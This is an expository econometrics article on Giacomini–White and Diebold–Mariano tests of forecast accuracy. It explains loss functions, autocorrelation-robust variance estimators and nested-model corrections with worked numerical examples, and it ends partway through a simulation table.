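# Giacomini–White tests of conditional predictive ability

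## What it means to compare two forecasts

The Giacomini–White test is a statistical test of whether information known in advance helps predict which of two forecasts of the same quantity will be more accurate. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, then both economists at the University of California, San Diego, proposed it in a 2003 working paper, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, and published the final version under the same title in *Econometrica* in 2006. Economists already had tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate on average, chiefly the one Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. But two forecasts can be equally accurate on average even if each is reliably better in circumstances that a forecaster could have recognized at the time.

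### Errors, losses and the loss difference

Suppose two forecasters predict inflation one quarter ahead. At date t they issue forecasts f and g of the outcome $Y_{t+\tau}$, where τ is the horizon, here one quarter. Once the outcome is known, each forecast has an error, equal to the outcome minus the forecast.

A loss function converts the forecast and the outcome into a single number for how bad the miss was. Squared error, $(Y-f)^2$, and absolute error, $|Y-f|$, are the usual choices. The loss difference is then

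$$\Delta L_{t+\tau} = L(Y_{t+\tau}, f_t) - L(Y_{t+\tau}, g_t),$$

so a positive value means that g did better. Here are four invented quarters, with inflation in percent:

| Quarter | Oil price rising at forecast date? | Outcome | f | g | ΔL, squared error | ΔL, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| 2 | no | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
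| 3 | yes | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 − 4 = +5 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| 4 | yes | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 − 1 = +3 | 2 − 1 = +1 |

The two forecasts tie under squared error, each with a total loss of 13. Under absolute error, f has the lower total, 5 against 7. The forecasts are the same in both columns, but squared error penalizes a three-point miss nine times as much as a one-point miss, while absolute error penalizes it three times as much.

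The comparison therefore depends on the loss function, and a careless choice can produce absurd rankings. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and scored three imaginary forecasters. The statistician knew the process that generated the data and forecast its true mean each day. The optimist forecast 5 every day, and the pessimist 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician had the lowest average loss, 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97.

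A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean of the possible outcomes, and expected absolute error by reporting the median. Gneiting's asset values were heavily skewed, with many small values and a few enormous ones, so the median was only 0.455 times the mean. A fourth forecaster who reported that median had an absolute loss of 0.86, lower than anyone else's. The statistician's absolute loss was higher because she reported the mean, not because she forecast badly. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) makes the same point about forecasts of violence, arguing that an evaluator who knows that forecasters reported means has good reason to score them by squared error, and that switching to absolute error afterwards is incoherent.

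Neither of these losses distinguishes a forecast that is too high from one that is too low. The distinction often matters, and Giacomini and White list several alternatives. One is linex loss, $\exp(ae) - ae - 1$ for an error e and a constant a. With a = 1, an outcome two points above the forecast gives a loss of about 4.39, while an outcome two points below gives about 1.14. A user can also score only whether the forecast got the direction of change right, or use an economic measure such as profit. In econometrics, though, squared error dominates. Of the 14 forecasting papers that Gneiting counted in the 2008 volumes of two leading econometrics journals, 13 used it.

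### Out-of-sample evaluation and estimation windows

Most forecasts in this literature come from statistical models with coefficients estimated from past data. Comparing two models by how closely they fit those data risks rewarding overfitting. A model with many coefficients can fit chance patterns in the sample along with stable relationships, and the chance patterns will not recur.

The usual remedy is to go back to an earlier date, estimate each model on the data up to then, forecast the next outcome, and record the loss. The researcher then moves forward one period and repeats the exercise. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) describes this as a kind of pretence. For example, with 120 months of data, one-month-ahead forecasts, and m = 60 observations for the first estimates, the first forecast is for month 61 and the last is for month 120, which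 gives n = 60 loss differences.

What remains open is which data to use after the first step. The data behind each set of estimates form the estimation window, and there are three common designs:

| Estimation window | Months behind the first forecast | Behind the second | Behind the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 1–60 | 2–61 | 60–119 |
| Fixed | 1–60 | 1–60 | 1–60 |
| Expanding | 1–60 | 1–61 | 1–119 |

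West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, call the expanding design "recursive", and many econometricians follow them. They also point out that with a fixed window, the coefficients never change but new data still enter each forecast as inputs. For example, a model with a coefficient on last month's inflation uses the latest inflation figure for each forecast.

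A larger m gives more precise coefficients, and a larger n gives more evidence about accuracy, but both must come from the same sample. Clark and McCracken found published studies with ratios of n to m from 0.05 to 10, but little guidance on how to choose the ratio. Giacomini and White compare forecasting methods, and they count the estimation window as part of the method, along with the model and its estimation procedure. A five-year rolling window and a ten-year one therefore give two different methods even when the equation is identical. A forecaster who suspects that the economy is changing may well prefer the shorter window, because it discards old data sooner, and can test whether it forecasts better.

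Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2002 that a researcher who wants to know whether a relationship exists in a stable population should use the whole sample, because an out-of-sample test holds data back and so wastes information. Giacomini and White agree, but they use out-of-sample tests for a different purpose, to choose a method for forecasting the future. A forecaster making that choice wants to know the errors each method actually made, including those caused by imprecise coefficient estimates.

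### Nested models

Imprecise coefficients cause particular trouble when the models are nested, meaning that one contains the other. For example, f might come from an autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own past values, and g from the same equation plus last quarter's output gap, a measure of how far the economy is from full capacity. The larger model becomes the smaller one when the coefficient on the output gap is zero.

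Now suppose that the output gap is in truth useless for predicting inflation. If both forecasters knew the true coefficients, their forecasts would be identical and every loss difference would be exactly zero. But they have to estimate, and the estimated coefficient on the output gap will differ from zero by chance. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, worked out the effect on squared error. Write e for the error of f. The error of g is then e + (f − g), and subtracting its square from e² leaves

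$$\Delta L = -2e\,(f-g) - (f-g)^2.$$

The first term should average about zero, because e is unrelated to the variables in either model. The second term is never positive. The average loss difference therefore tends to be negative, meaning that the smaller model has the lower loss. The only reason is the noise in estimating one unnecessary coefficient.

The smaller model can also forecast better when the output gap does matter, if the gap's effect is too weak to estimate well from the available data. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, therefore distinguish accuracy at the true coefficients from accuracy at the estimated ones. A researcher can be right that the larger model would be more accurate with unlimited data and still get better forecasts this year from the smaller one.

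### What the forecaster knew

We have not yet used the oil-price column in the table of invented quarters. It matters because both forecasters could have filled it in before they knew the outcome.

Econometricians call everything known at date t the information set, written $\mathcal{F}_t$. It includes past inflation, past oil prices, the two forecasts, and the loss differences for all outcomes observed so far, but not next quarter's inflation. The unconditional expectation of the next loss difference, $E[\Delta L_{t+\tau}]$, averages over every situation that might arise. The conditional expectation, $E[\Delta L_{t+\tau} \mid \mathcal{F}_t]$, averages only over what could still happen, given what is known at t.

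Imagine that the four quarters reflect a lasting pattern, that oil prices rise half the time, and that nothing else known in advance matters. Under squared error the expected loss difference is −4 when oil is not rising and +4 when it is. The unconditional expectation is the average of the two,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(+4) = 0.$$

In general, averaging the conditional expectation over all situations gives the unconditional expectation. So if the conditional expectation is zero at every date, the unconditional expectation must also be zero. The reverse does not follow, as the oil example shows. Clark and McCracken note that the unconditional expectation is a special case of the conditional one, in which the analyst conditions on nothing.

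Four quarters are far too few to establish such a pattern. If independent tosses of a fair coin decided the sign of each loss difference, the signs would line up perfectly with the oil column, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

### Null hypothesis, size and power

A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when a pattern is too strong to attribute to chance. It starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, which here is some version of "neither forecast is better". The researcher computes a statistic from the data and rejects the null when the statistic falls in a region where it would rarely fall if the null were true.

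Orloff and Bloom (2022), in the MIT course notes *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I*, illustrate size and power with a coin tossed ten times. Their test rejects the null hypothesis that the coin is fair if it lands heads at most twice or at least eight times. The size of the test is the probability of rejecting a true null, here 0.11. Its power is the probability of rejecting a false null, which depends on how false the null is. The power is 0.18 for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and 0.38 for one that does so 70% of the time. The test therefore fails to reject for the 60% coin more than four times in five, so a failure to reject is not proof that the coin is fair. Likewise, when two forecasts are compared over a short record, "no significant difference" may mean only that the record is short. More data usually raise the power.

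A test's actual size can also differ from its intended size. Clark and West simulated one-step forecasts from nested models and used an ordinary test, with an intended size of 10%, to check whether the larger model was better. Across 48 sets of simulations, the median actual size was below 1%. The cause is the term $-(f-g)^2$, which lowers the average loss difference when the researcher is looking for a positive one. A test that so rarely rejects a true null will also miss many larger models that do forecast better.

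The usual statistic for the average loss difference is the sample mean divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary from sample to sample. Suppose 100 loss differences have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√100 = 0.15, and the statistic is 2.0. If the null is true, the statistic approximately follows the standard normal distribution in large samples, so it falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore narrowly rejects the null. A one-sided test would use a critical value of 1.645 at the 5% level or 1.282 at the 10% level. The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the loss differences are not correlated with their own past values (autocorrelated), but for forecasts several steps ahead they usually are.

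Conditional tests often involve several averages, such as the mean loss difference and a measure of how the loss difference moves with the oil price. The sum of the squares of q independent standard normal statistics has a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The University of South Carolina's *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions* lists the 5% critical values as 3.84 (1.96 squared) for one degree of freedom, 5.99 for two, 7.81 for three and 9.49 for four.

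Adding a second statistic can raise or lower the power of a test. Two independent statistics of 1.8 each fall short of the 5% critical value of 1.96, but their squares sum to 6.48, which exceeds the joint test's critical value of 5.99. A statistic of 2.1 would reject by itself, but combined with an uninformative 0.3, it gives a sum of only 4.50, and the joint test does not reject. A researcher who adds variables without good reason to think that they predict the loss difference loses power.

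### Two questions

Comparing two forecasts can mean asking whether they are equally accurate on average, or whether we could have told in advance which would do better. Giacomini and White phrase the second question as "can we predict which forecast will be more accurate at a future date?" Someone who must pick one forecast and stay with it mainly needs an answer to the first question, while someone free to switch every quarter can also use an answer to the second. In the invented table, f and g each have a squared error of 13 when used throughout, but using f when oil is not rising and g when it is reduces the error to 5.

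## Why forecasts several steps ahead have autocorrelated errors, and the variance corrections of 1980–1994

The simple formula for the standard error usually fails for forecasts made several steps ahead, because successive forecast errors have some of the same causes.

### Overlapping errors

Suppose a forecaster predicts the price level four quarters ahead, so τ = 4, and issues a new forecast every quarter. Each quarter brings an unforeseeable shock, written ε, that moves the price level permanently. A forecaster who understood the process perfectly would still miss by the sum of the four shocks that arrive between the forecast and the outcome:

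| Forecast made in quarter | Outcome in quarter | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄ |
| 1 | 5 | ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅ |
| 2 | 6 | ε₃ + ε₄ + ε₅ + ε₆ |
| 3 | 7 | ε₄ + ε₅ + ε₆ + ε₇ |
| 4 | 8 | ε₅ + ε₆ + ε₇ + ε₈ |

The first two errors share three of their four shocks, and the first and last share none. If the shocks are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between two errors is the fraction of shocks they share. It is 3/4 for errors one quarter apart (lag 1), 1/2 at lag 2, 1/4 at lag 3, and zero from lag 4 onwards.

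The cut-off does not require equal shocks. By quarter 4 the forecaster knows the error of the quarter-0 forecast in full, and an ideal forecast leaves no error that known facts could have predicted. Ideal τ-step errors can therefore be correlated at lags 1 to τ − 1, but not beyond. How strongly depends on the process. If inflation closes half of its gap to a long-run average each quarter, old shocks fade, and the four-step error is

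$$\varepsilon_{t+4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_{t+3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon_{t+2} + \tfrac{1}{8}\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The correlations at the first three lags are then about 0.49, 0.24 and 0.09.

Economists studying currency markets had to deal with overlapping forecast errors. A forward exchange rate is a price agreed today for currency delivered later. Hansen and Hodrick (1980), in *Forward Exchange Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates*, examined whether the forward rate was the best available forecast of the exchange rate on the delivery date. Researchers could observe forward rates far more often than once per contract, so the errors overlapped. *Expectations and the Forward Exchange Rate* uses weekly data and one-month contracts, so τ is about four, and concludes that ordinary regression analysis is incorrect in that setting. Hansen and Hodrick (1983), in *Risk Averse Speculation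 in the Forward Foreign Exchange Market*, used two observations a week. Their one-month forecasts looked nine observations ahead, so even an ideal forecast's errors would be correlated up to lag 8.

### The long-run variance

Let $\gamma_j$ be the autocovariance of the loss difference at lag j, meaning the covariance between two values j periods apart. At lag 0 it is the ordinary variance, $\gamma_0$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. Among n loss differences there are n pairs at lag 0 and, counting both orders, 2(n − j) pairs at lag j. Dividing by n gives the variance of the sample mean, scaled up by √n:

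$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\sqrt{n}\,\overline{\Delta L}\right) = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)\gamma_j .$$

As n grows, the factor 1 − j/n approaches one at every fixed lag. The limit is the long-run variance, which Stock (2015), in *Heteroskedasticity- and Autocorrelation-Robust Inference*, derives in the same way:

$$\Omega = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j .$$

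The right standard error for the mean is therefore √(Ω/n). The simple formula uses √(γ₀/n), which is too small when the autocovariances are mostly positive.

To see how much this matters, take two forecasts that are equally good by construction. Let u be the unforecastable part of the outcome. Forecast f is always c above the true conditional mean, and g is always c below it, so their errors are u − c and u + c. Under squared error,

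$$\Delta L = (u-c)^2 - (u+c)^2 = -4cu .$$

Nothing known at the forecast date predicts u, so the expected loss difference is zero at every date and any rejection is a mistake. The loss difference is just a multiple of u, so it has the same autocorrelations. If u is the sum of four equal independent shocks, they are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and

$$\Omega = \gamma_0\left[1 + 2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\right] = 4\gamma_0 .$$

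A researcher who ignores the overlap gets a standard error half the correct size, which doubles the t-statistic. The test then rejects whenever the correct statistic is beyond ±0.98, which happens about 33% of the time instead of 5%. A longer record does not help, because the standard error is too small by the same factor at any large n.

In the earlier example of 100 loss differences with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the simple formula gave a statistic of 2.0. If those differences came from forecasts like these, the standard error would be 0.30 and the statistic 1.0, which is no evidence against equal accuracy.

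With equal shocks, Ω is always τ times γ₀, so the problem grows with the horizon:

| Horizon τ | Ω divided by γ₀ | Uncorrected statistic too large by a factor of | Actual size of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 17% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 57% |

The test over-rejects less when shocks fade. If u follows the inflation process above, Ω is about 2.65 times γ₀ and the four-step test rejects about 23% of the time.

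### Hansen and Hodrick's equal weights

If theory implies that the autocovariances stop at lag τ − 1, the obvious estimator adds up the sample autocovariances to that point and gives each the same weight:

$$\hat\Omega = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\tau-1}\hat\gamma_j .$$

This is the Hansen–Hodrick estimator, and the original Diebold–Mariano statistic uses the same sum. In the ±c example, the sum converges to the correct value, 4γ₀.

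Hansen and Hodrick used the estimator in regressions that tried to predict the forward rate's error from variables known in advance. A regression with several coefficients requires a covariance matrix instead of a single variance, and each error is multiplied by the predictors. In their 1980 formula, they assumed that the variances and covariances of the errors did not depend on the predictors. They dropped that assumption for one of their 1983 models, allowing the errors to be larger in some circumstances than in others (heteroskedasticity).

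A simpler way to handle overlap is to keep only every τ-th forecast. In the ±c example this loses no precision, because the average of 25 non-overlapping loss differences has the same variance as the average of all 100. But that example is a special case because its shocks are equal. With the fading shocks, thinning raises the variance of the average by about 51%. Hansen and Hodrick proved in 1980 that using all the data beats thinning in large samples. Overlapping observations still hold less information than the same number of non-overlapping ones. In a comment published with the 1983 chapter, Craig Hakkio pointed out that its 512 observations included only 59 that did not overlap.

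Generalized least squares, the textbook treatment for correlated errors, does not solve the problem either. In a simple version, it subtracts a fraction of the previous observation from each observation to leave uncorrelated errors. This works only if today's predictors are unrelated to earlier errors. In forecasting they usually are related, because a shock that caused last quarter's forecast error also affects this quarter's inflation figure, which may be a predictor. The estimated coefficients would then be wrong however large the sample.

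The equal-weight estimator can also produce a negative estimate of the variance, which is impossible for a true variance. For two-step forecasts, as Stock shows, this happens whenever the first sample autocorrelation is below −0.5. Take the loss differences 1, −1, 1, −1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. The three products of neighboring values sum to −3, so the first autocovariance is −3/4 and the estimate is 1 − 2(3/4) = −0.5. The test statistic requires the square root of this estimate, so it cannot be computed. The true autocorrelations produced by overlap are positive, which makes a negative estimate unlikely in long samples, but in short samples the estimated autocorrelations can differ greatly from the true ones.

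The Hansen–Hodrick estimator can be biased at long horizons even when it is positive. Hodrick (1992) showed this by simulation in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, which used monthly data to predict stock returns over periods of up to four years. One of his alternatives, which Lars Hansen had suggested, avoids summing autocovariances. Under the null hypothesis of unpredictable returns, a k-month error is the sum of k one-month errors. Hodrick therefore multiplied each one-month error by the sum of the k latest values of the predictors and took the variance of the product, which cannot be negative. The method suits returns because they add up over time, but squared-error loss differences can seldom be split into one-step pieces in this way.

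### Newey and West's declining weights

Newey and West (1987), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, solved the problem of negative estimates by giving distant autocovariances less weight:

$$\hat\Omega_{NW} = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{M}\right)\hat\gamma_j .$$

The bandwidth M (unrelated to the estimation window m) sets how quickly the weights fall. Some authors and programs instead report the number of lags included, M − 1. "Positive semi-definite" extends "never negative" to matrices. It means that no weighted combination of the averages under test can have a negative estimated variance.

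These weights prevent a negative variance estimate because they make it a sum of squares divided by nM. The calculation subtracts the mean from each loss difference, adds up every run of M consecutive values, and squares each total. Runs that extend past either end of the sample count too, with zeros for the missing values. Two values j periods apart appear together in M − j runs, so dividing by nM gives each autocovariance the weight 1 − j/M. For the series 1, −1, 1, −1 with M = 2, the run totals are 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. Their squares sum to 2, and dividing by 8 gives 0.25, where equal weights gave −0.5.

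The price is a bias toward zero when the true autocovariances are positive. With M = 4, the weights are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Applied to the true autocorrelations in the ±c example, which happen to be the same three numbers, they give

$$1 + 2\left(\tfrac{9}{16}+\tfrac{4}{16}+\tfrac{1}{16}\right) = 2.75,$$

when the correct value is 4. The standard error is about 17% too small, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 10% of the time. That is much better than 33%, but still twice the intended rate. Setting M equal to τ at longer horizons does slightly worse, with a rejection rate that levels off near 11%.

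### Choosing the bandwidth

A larger M reduces the bias. In the ±c example, the Newey–West formula gives 4 − 5/M, which is 3.375 at M = 8, with a rejection rate of about 7%, and 3.75 at M = 20, with a rate of about 6%. But each extra autocovariance has to be estimated, which makes the sum noisier. The bandwidth M must therefore grow with the sample size to remove the bias, but more slowly than the sample size to limit the noise.

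In *Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation*, Andrews (1991) derived the weights and bandwidths that minimize the mean squared error of the estimate, which is its squared bias plus its variance. For the Newey–West weights in the ±c example, with γ₀ set to 1, the squared bias is 25/M². A standard large-sample approximation puts the variance at (4/3)(M/n)Ω², or about 21.3M/n. The sum is smallest when M is about 1.33n^{1/3}, which is roughly 6 for 100 loss differences. At M = 6, the bias alone still produces a rejection rate of about 8%.

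The calculation needs the true autocovariances, which are unknown, so Andrews introduced automatic bandwidths that estimate the necessary quantities from the data. Newey and West (1994), in *Automatic Lag Selection in Covariance Matrix Estimation*, proposed another automatic method and proved that in large samples it matches a method that is optimal by the same kind of criterion.

Many researchers use a fixed formula instead. Stock gives the textbook rule M = 0.75n^{1/3}. In *ForeComp*, a paper on software for comparing forecasts, Shin and Schor (2026) list that rule and M = 4(n/100)^{2/9}, which they credit to Newey and West's 1994 paper. They round both up, so each gives M = 4 for 100 observations. The second formula simplifies the 1994 method, which has both a bandwidth and a lag-selection parameter used to choose it. EViews' *Kernel Function Properties*, part of the manual for a statistics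 program, lists a different growth rate for each. Defaults can also differ between programs. According to R Documentation's *NeweyWest*, users must switch off prewhitening, a preliminary step that filters out some of the autocorrelation, to obtain the 1987 estimator.

Neither formula depends on the horizon, so both are risky for multi-step forecasts. According to Stock, the textbook rule assumes that the predictor and the regression error each follow an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5. If the two are independent, their product has a first autocorrelation of only 0.25, compared with 0.75 in the ±c example. For 12-step forecasts with equal shocks and 100 observations, the long-run variance should be 12 times the ordinary variance, but M = 4 gives only about 3.6 times. As a result, the nominal 5% test rejects about 28% of the time.

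Setting M by the horizon alone is not safe either, because the cut-off at lag τ − 1 applies to ideal errors. Shin and Schor note that loss differences can stay correlated beyond that lag because forecasts are suboptimal, models are misspecified or coefficients are estimated. In the earlier oil-price example, if oil prices tended to rise or fall for years at a time, the loss differences would be correlated over years, even for one-step forecasts. Hansen and Hodrick faced a similar problem in 1983. For one of their models, they no longer assumed that the regressions were optimal forecasts, so they dropped the cut-off and used an estimator that allows correlation at any lag.

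A bandwidth chosen to minimize mean squared error may not give a reliable test. Newey and West reported in 1994 that their automatic method performed "tolerably well" in simulations but distorted the size of tests. Stock is more critical, saying that estimators of this generation control size very badly even when autocorrelation is modest. Mean squared error depends on the square of the bias, but the error in the rejection rate depends on the bias itself. A test with accurate size therefore needs a larger bandwidth M than the one that minimizes mean squared error. The larger M makes the variance estimate noisier, so the test also needs different critical values, which later fixed-smoothing methods supply.

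## Testing equal average accuracy: Diebold–Mariano and West, 1995–2001

Once a researcher has estimated the long-run variance, a test of equal average accuracy takes one more step. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, divided the mean loss difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\overline{\Delta L}}{\sqrt{\hat\Omega/n}} .$$

In large samples, the usual standard normal critical values apply.

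Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, had already listed the restrictions of earlier tests that theirs removed. The loss function need not be squared error, or even symmetric. The errors can be non-normal, biased, autocorrelated, and correlated between the two forecasters. Correlation between forecasters is common because a surprise that hurts one usually hurts the other. Suppose each series of losses has a variance of 4 and their correlation is 0.8. The variance of the loss difference is then 4 + 4 − 2(3.2) = 1.6. A researcher who treated the two series as independent would use 8, making the standard error more than twice as large as it should be. Working with the loss difference avoids this problem because its variance already reflects the correlation.

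### A regression on a constant

The same statistic comes out of a very small regression,

$$\Delta L_{t+\tau} = \alpha + \eta_{t+\tau},$$

with no predictors except a constant. Least squares chooses the α that minimizes the sum of squared residuals, which is the sample mean of ΔL. The residuals are the deviations from that mean, so a HAC estimator applied to them gives the same $\hat\Omega$ as before, and the standard error of α is $\sqrt{\hat\Omega/n}$. The t-statistic on the constant is therefore DM, as long as the program uses the same weights and bandwidth. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic, and attribute its immediate success to this simplicity and to the range of loss functions it allows. The regression form is also easy to extend, since a researcher can add variables known at the forecast date.

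### What the test assumes

The test makes assumptions only about the loss differences. These must be covariance stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and autocovariances are the same at every date. They must also have short memory, meaning that the autocovariances die out quickly enough to have a finite sum. Because the test takes the forecasts as given, it applies equally to survey answers, a central bank's judgment, or a model whose details are secret.

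A mean that changes over time violates the first assumption. Suppose g is better by 1 on average in the first half of the record, f is better by 1 on average in the second half, and the differences also contain independent noise with a variance of 1. The overall average is zero, but deviations from it tend to keep the same sign for half the record, which a HAC estimator treats as strong autocorrelation. With Newey–West weights and M = 4, the estimate of Ω is about 5. The correct value is 1, because only the noise contributes to the sampling variance of the mean. The test therefore almost never rejects. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) proved that the size of the standard test falls to zero in large samples when the mean varies, and that its power can fall too.

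### The small-sample correction

In short samples, the estimate of Ω tends to be too small even when the assumptions hold. Using deviations from the sample mean instead of the true mean lowers each sample autocovariance by roughly the variance of the sample mean. The equal-weight sum has 2τ − 1 terms, counting each lag from 1 to τ − 1 twice, so the shortfall grows with the horizon.

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

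$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2\tau + \tau(\tau-1)/n}{n}}$$

and taking critical values from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 40 four-step forecasts, the numerator is 40 + 1 − 8 + 12/40 = 33.3, and the factor is √(33.3/40) = 0.912. A DM statistic of 2.10 becomes 1.92. The original test rejects at the 5% level, because 2.10 exceeds 1.96, but the corrected test does not, because 1.92 is below the t critical value of 2.02. For one-step forecasts, the corrected statistic is exactly the t-statistic that an ordinary regression program reports for the constant.

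The factor suits the equal-weight estimator, but it cannot correct a negative variance estimate. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test automatically rejects. They expected negative estimates to be rare. But Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated six-step forecasts and got negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with 8.

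### West's theory for estimated models

When forecasts come from estimated models, the errors in the coefficients affect many forecasts at once. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, developed a theory that allows for this. His null hypothesis concerns the population coefficients β\*, the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data:

$$E[\Delta L_{t+\tau}(\beta^*)] = 0 .$$

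The researcher, however, observes only the loss differences at the estimated coefficients $\hat\beta_t$. For small estimation errors,

$$\overline{\Delta L(\hat\beta)} \approx \overline{\Delta L(\beta^*)} + F\,\overline{(\hat\beta_t - \beta^*)},$$

where F is the expected change in the loss difference per unit change in the coefficients. Estimation error is thus no part of the hypothesis. It enters only the variance of the average, which West splits into three parts. With a single coefficient, they are

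$$\Omega_W = S + 2\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 V .$$

S is the long-run variance of the loss difference at β\*, V is the variance due to estimation, and C is the covariance between the two sources of variation. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on the estimation window and the ratio n/m.

The theory also covers measures of a single forecast's performance, and one of these gives the simplest illustration. Suppose the outcomes are independent with variance σ², the forecast is the average of past outcomes, and the researcher tests whether the mean forecast error is zero. With a fixed window, the mean error is the average of the last n outcomes minus the average of the first m, so its variance is σ²/n + σ²/m. When n = m, this is twice the σ²/n that the usual formula gives, however long the record. Here S and V both equal σ² and C equals −σ², so West's formula gives the following results for n = m:

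| Estimation window | λ₁ | λ₂ | Ω_W divided by σ² | Actual size of an uncorrected 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1 | 5% |
| Rolling | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.6% |
| Fixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 17% |

With a rolling window, an unusually high outcome produces a positive forecast error, then raises later forecasts and so lowers later errors. The two effects partly cancel, so the uncorrected test rejects too rarely. With an expanding window, the covariance between estimation error and forecast errors exactly offsets the extra variance from estimating the parameters.

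The most common comparison, in which the researcher estimates two non-nested models by least squares and also evaluates them by squared error, needs no correction. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize squared error, and near a minimum a small change in the coefficients has almost no effect on that error, so F is zero. As Clark and McCracken explain in their 2010 survey, Ω_W then equals S, and the researcher can use DM as it stands. DM also needs no correction under any loss function if n is very small relative to m. But F need not be zero if the researcher fits the models by least squares and scores them by a different loss, such as linex.

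### Why nested models break the theory

West's theory requires Ω_W to be positive. But in the earlier example of two nested inflation models, if the output gap does not help predict inflation, every loss difference at β\* is zero, and so are S, C, F and Ω_W.

This matters because the hypothesis being tested is often that an extra variable is useless. Clark and McCracken (1999) note in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models* that, since Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff's work on exchange rates in the 1980s, economists have commonly compared forecasts with and without a variable to test whether it has predictive power.

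In practice the estimated forecasts differ slightly, so a program will still report a DM statistic. But as m grows, both the mean loss difference and its standard error shrink to zero, and the ratio of the two does not approach a standard normal variable. A fixed window and one-step forecasts show what it approaches instead. Let x be the output gap, scaled to have variance one and unrelated to the other predictors, and let δ be the error in its estimated coefficient. The forecasts differ by δx, apart from smaller terms, so

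$$\Delta L = 2e\,\delta x - \delta^2x^2 .$$

If e has constant variance σ², the sum of n such terms has a mean of −nδ² and a standard deviation of about 2σ|δ|√n. Since δ itself has a standard deviation of about σ/√m, dividing one by the other gives

$$DM \approx Z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n/m}\;|Z_2| ,$$

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The second term always favors the smaller model. More data do not remove it unless m grows faster than n. With n = m, a one-sided test for the superiority of the larger model, with an intended size of 10%, rejects only about 5% of the time.

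### Clark and McCracken's critical values

With an expanding or rolling window, δ changes from one forecast to the next, which makes the distribution harder to derive. McCracken worked it out for the DM statistic in a 1999 manuscript. In their joint paper, which appeared in final form in 2001, Clark and McCracken did the same for tests of forecast encompassing. Forecast f encompasses g if no mixture of the two has a lower expected squared error than f alone. The test uses the average of

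$$c = e_f(e_f - e_g),$$

where $e_f$ and $e_g$ are the two errors. A positive average means that g adds something useful. In this notation, the earlier formula for the squared-error loss difference becomes

$$\Delta L = 2c - (f-g)^2 .$$

An encompassing test therefore leaves out the second term, which penalizes the larger model. Clark and West later reached the same quantity by adding (f − g)² back to the loss difference, which leaves 2c. They recommended ordinary normal critical values and accepted that the test's actual size would be slightly below the intended one.

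Clark and McCracken's distributions involve Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. For one-step forecasts with constant error variance, the distributions depend only on the number of extra coefficients and on n/m. The critical values came from 5,000 simulated draws for each case. With an expanding window, one extra coefficient and n = m, the 10% critical value for the encompassing t-statistic is 0.955, compared with 1.282 for a standard normal variable.

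They then simulated data in which the extra variable was useless. With an expanding window, m = 100 and an intended size of 10%, the tests rejected this often:

| n | DM, normal critical value | DM, new critical value | Encompassing, normal critical value | Encompassing, new critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8% | 15.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| 40 | 4.0% | 11.8% | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 10.7% | 6.5% | 11.0% |
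| 200 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 5.7% | 10.4% |

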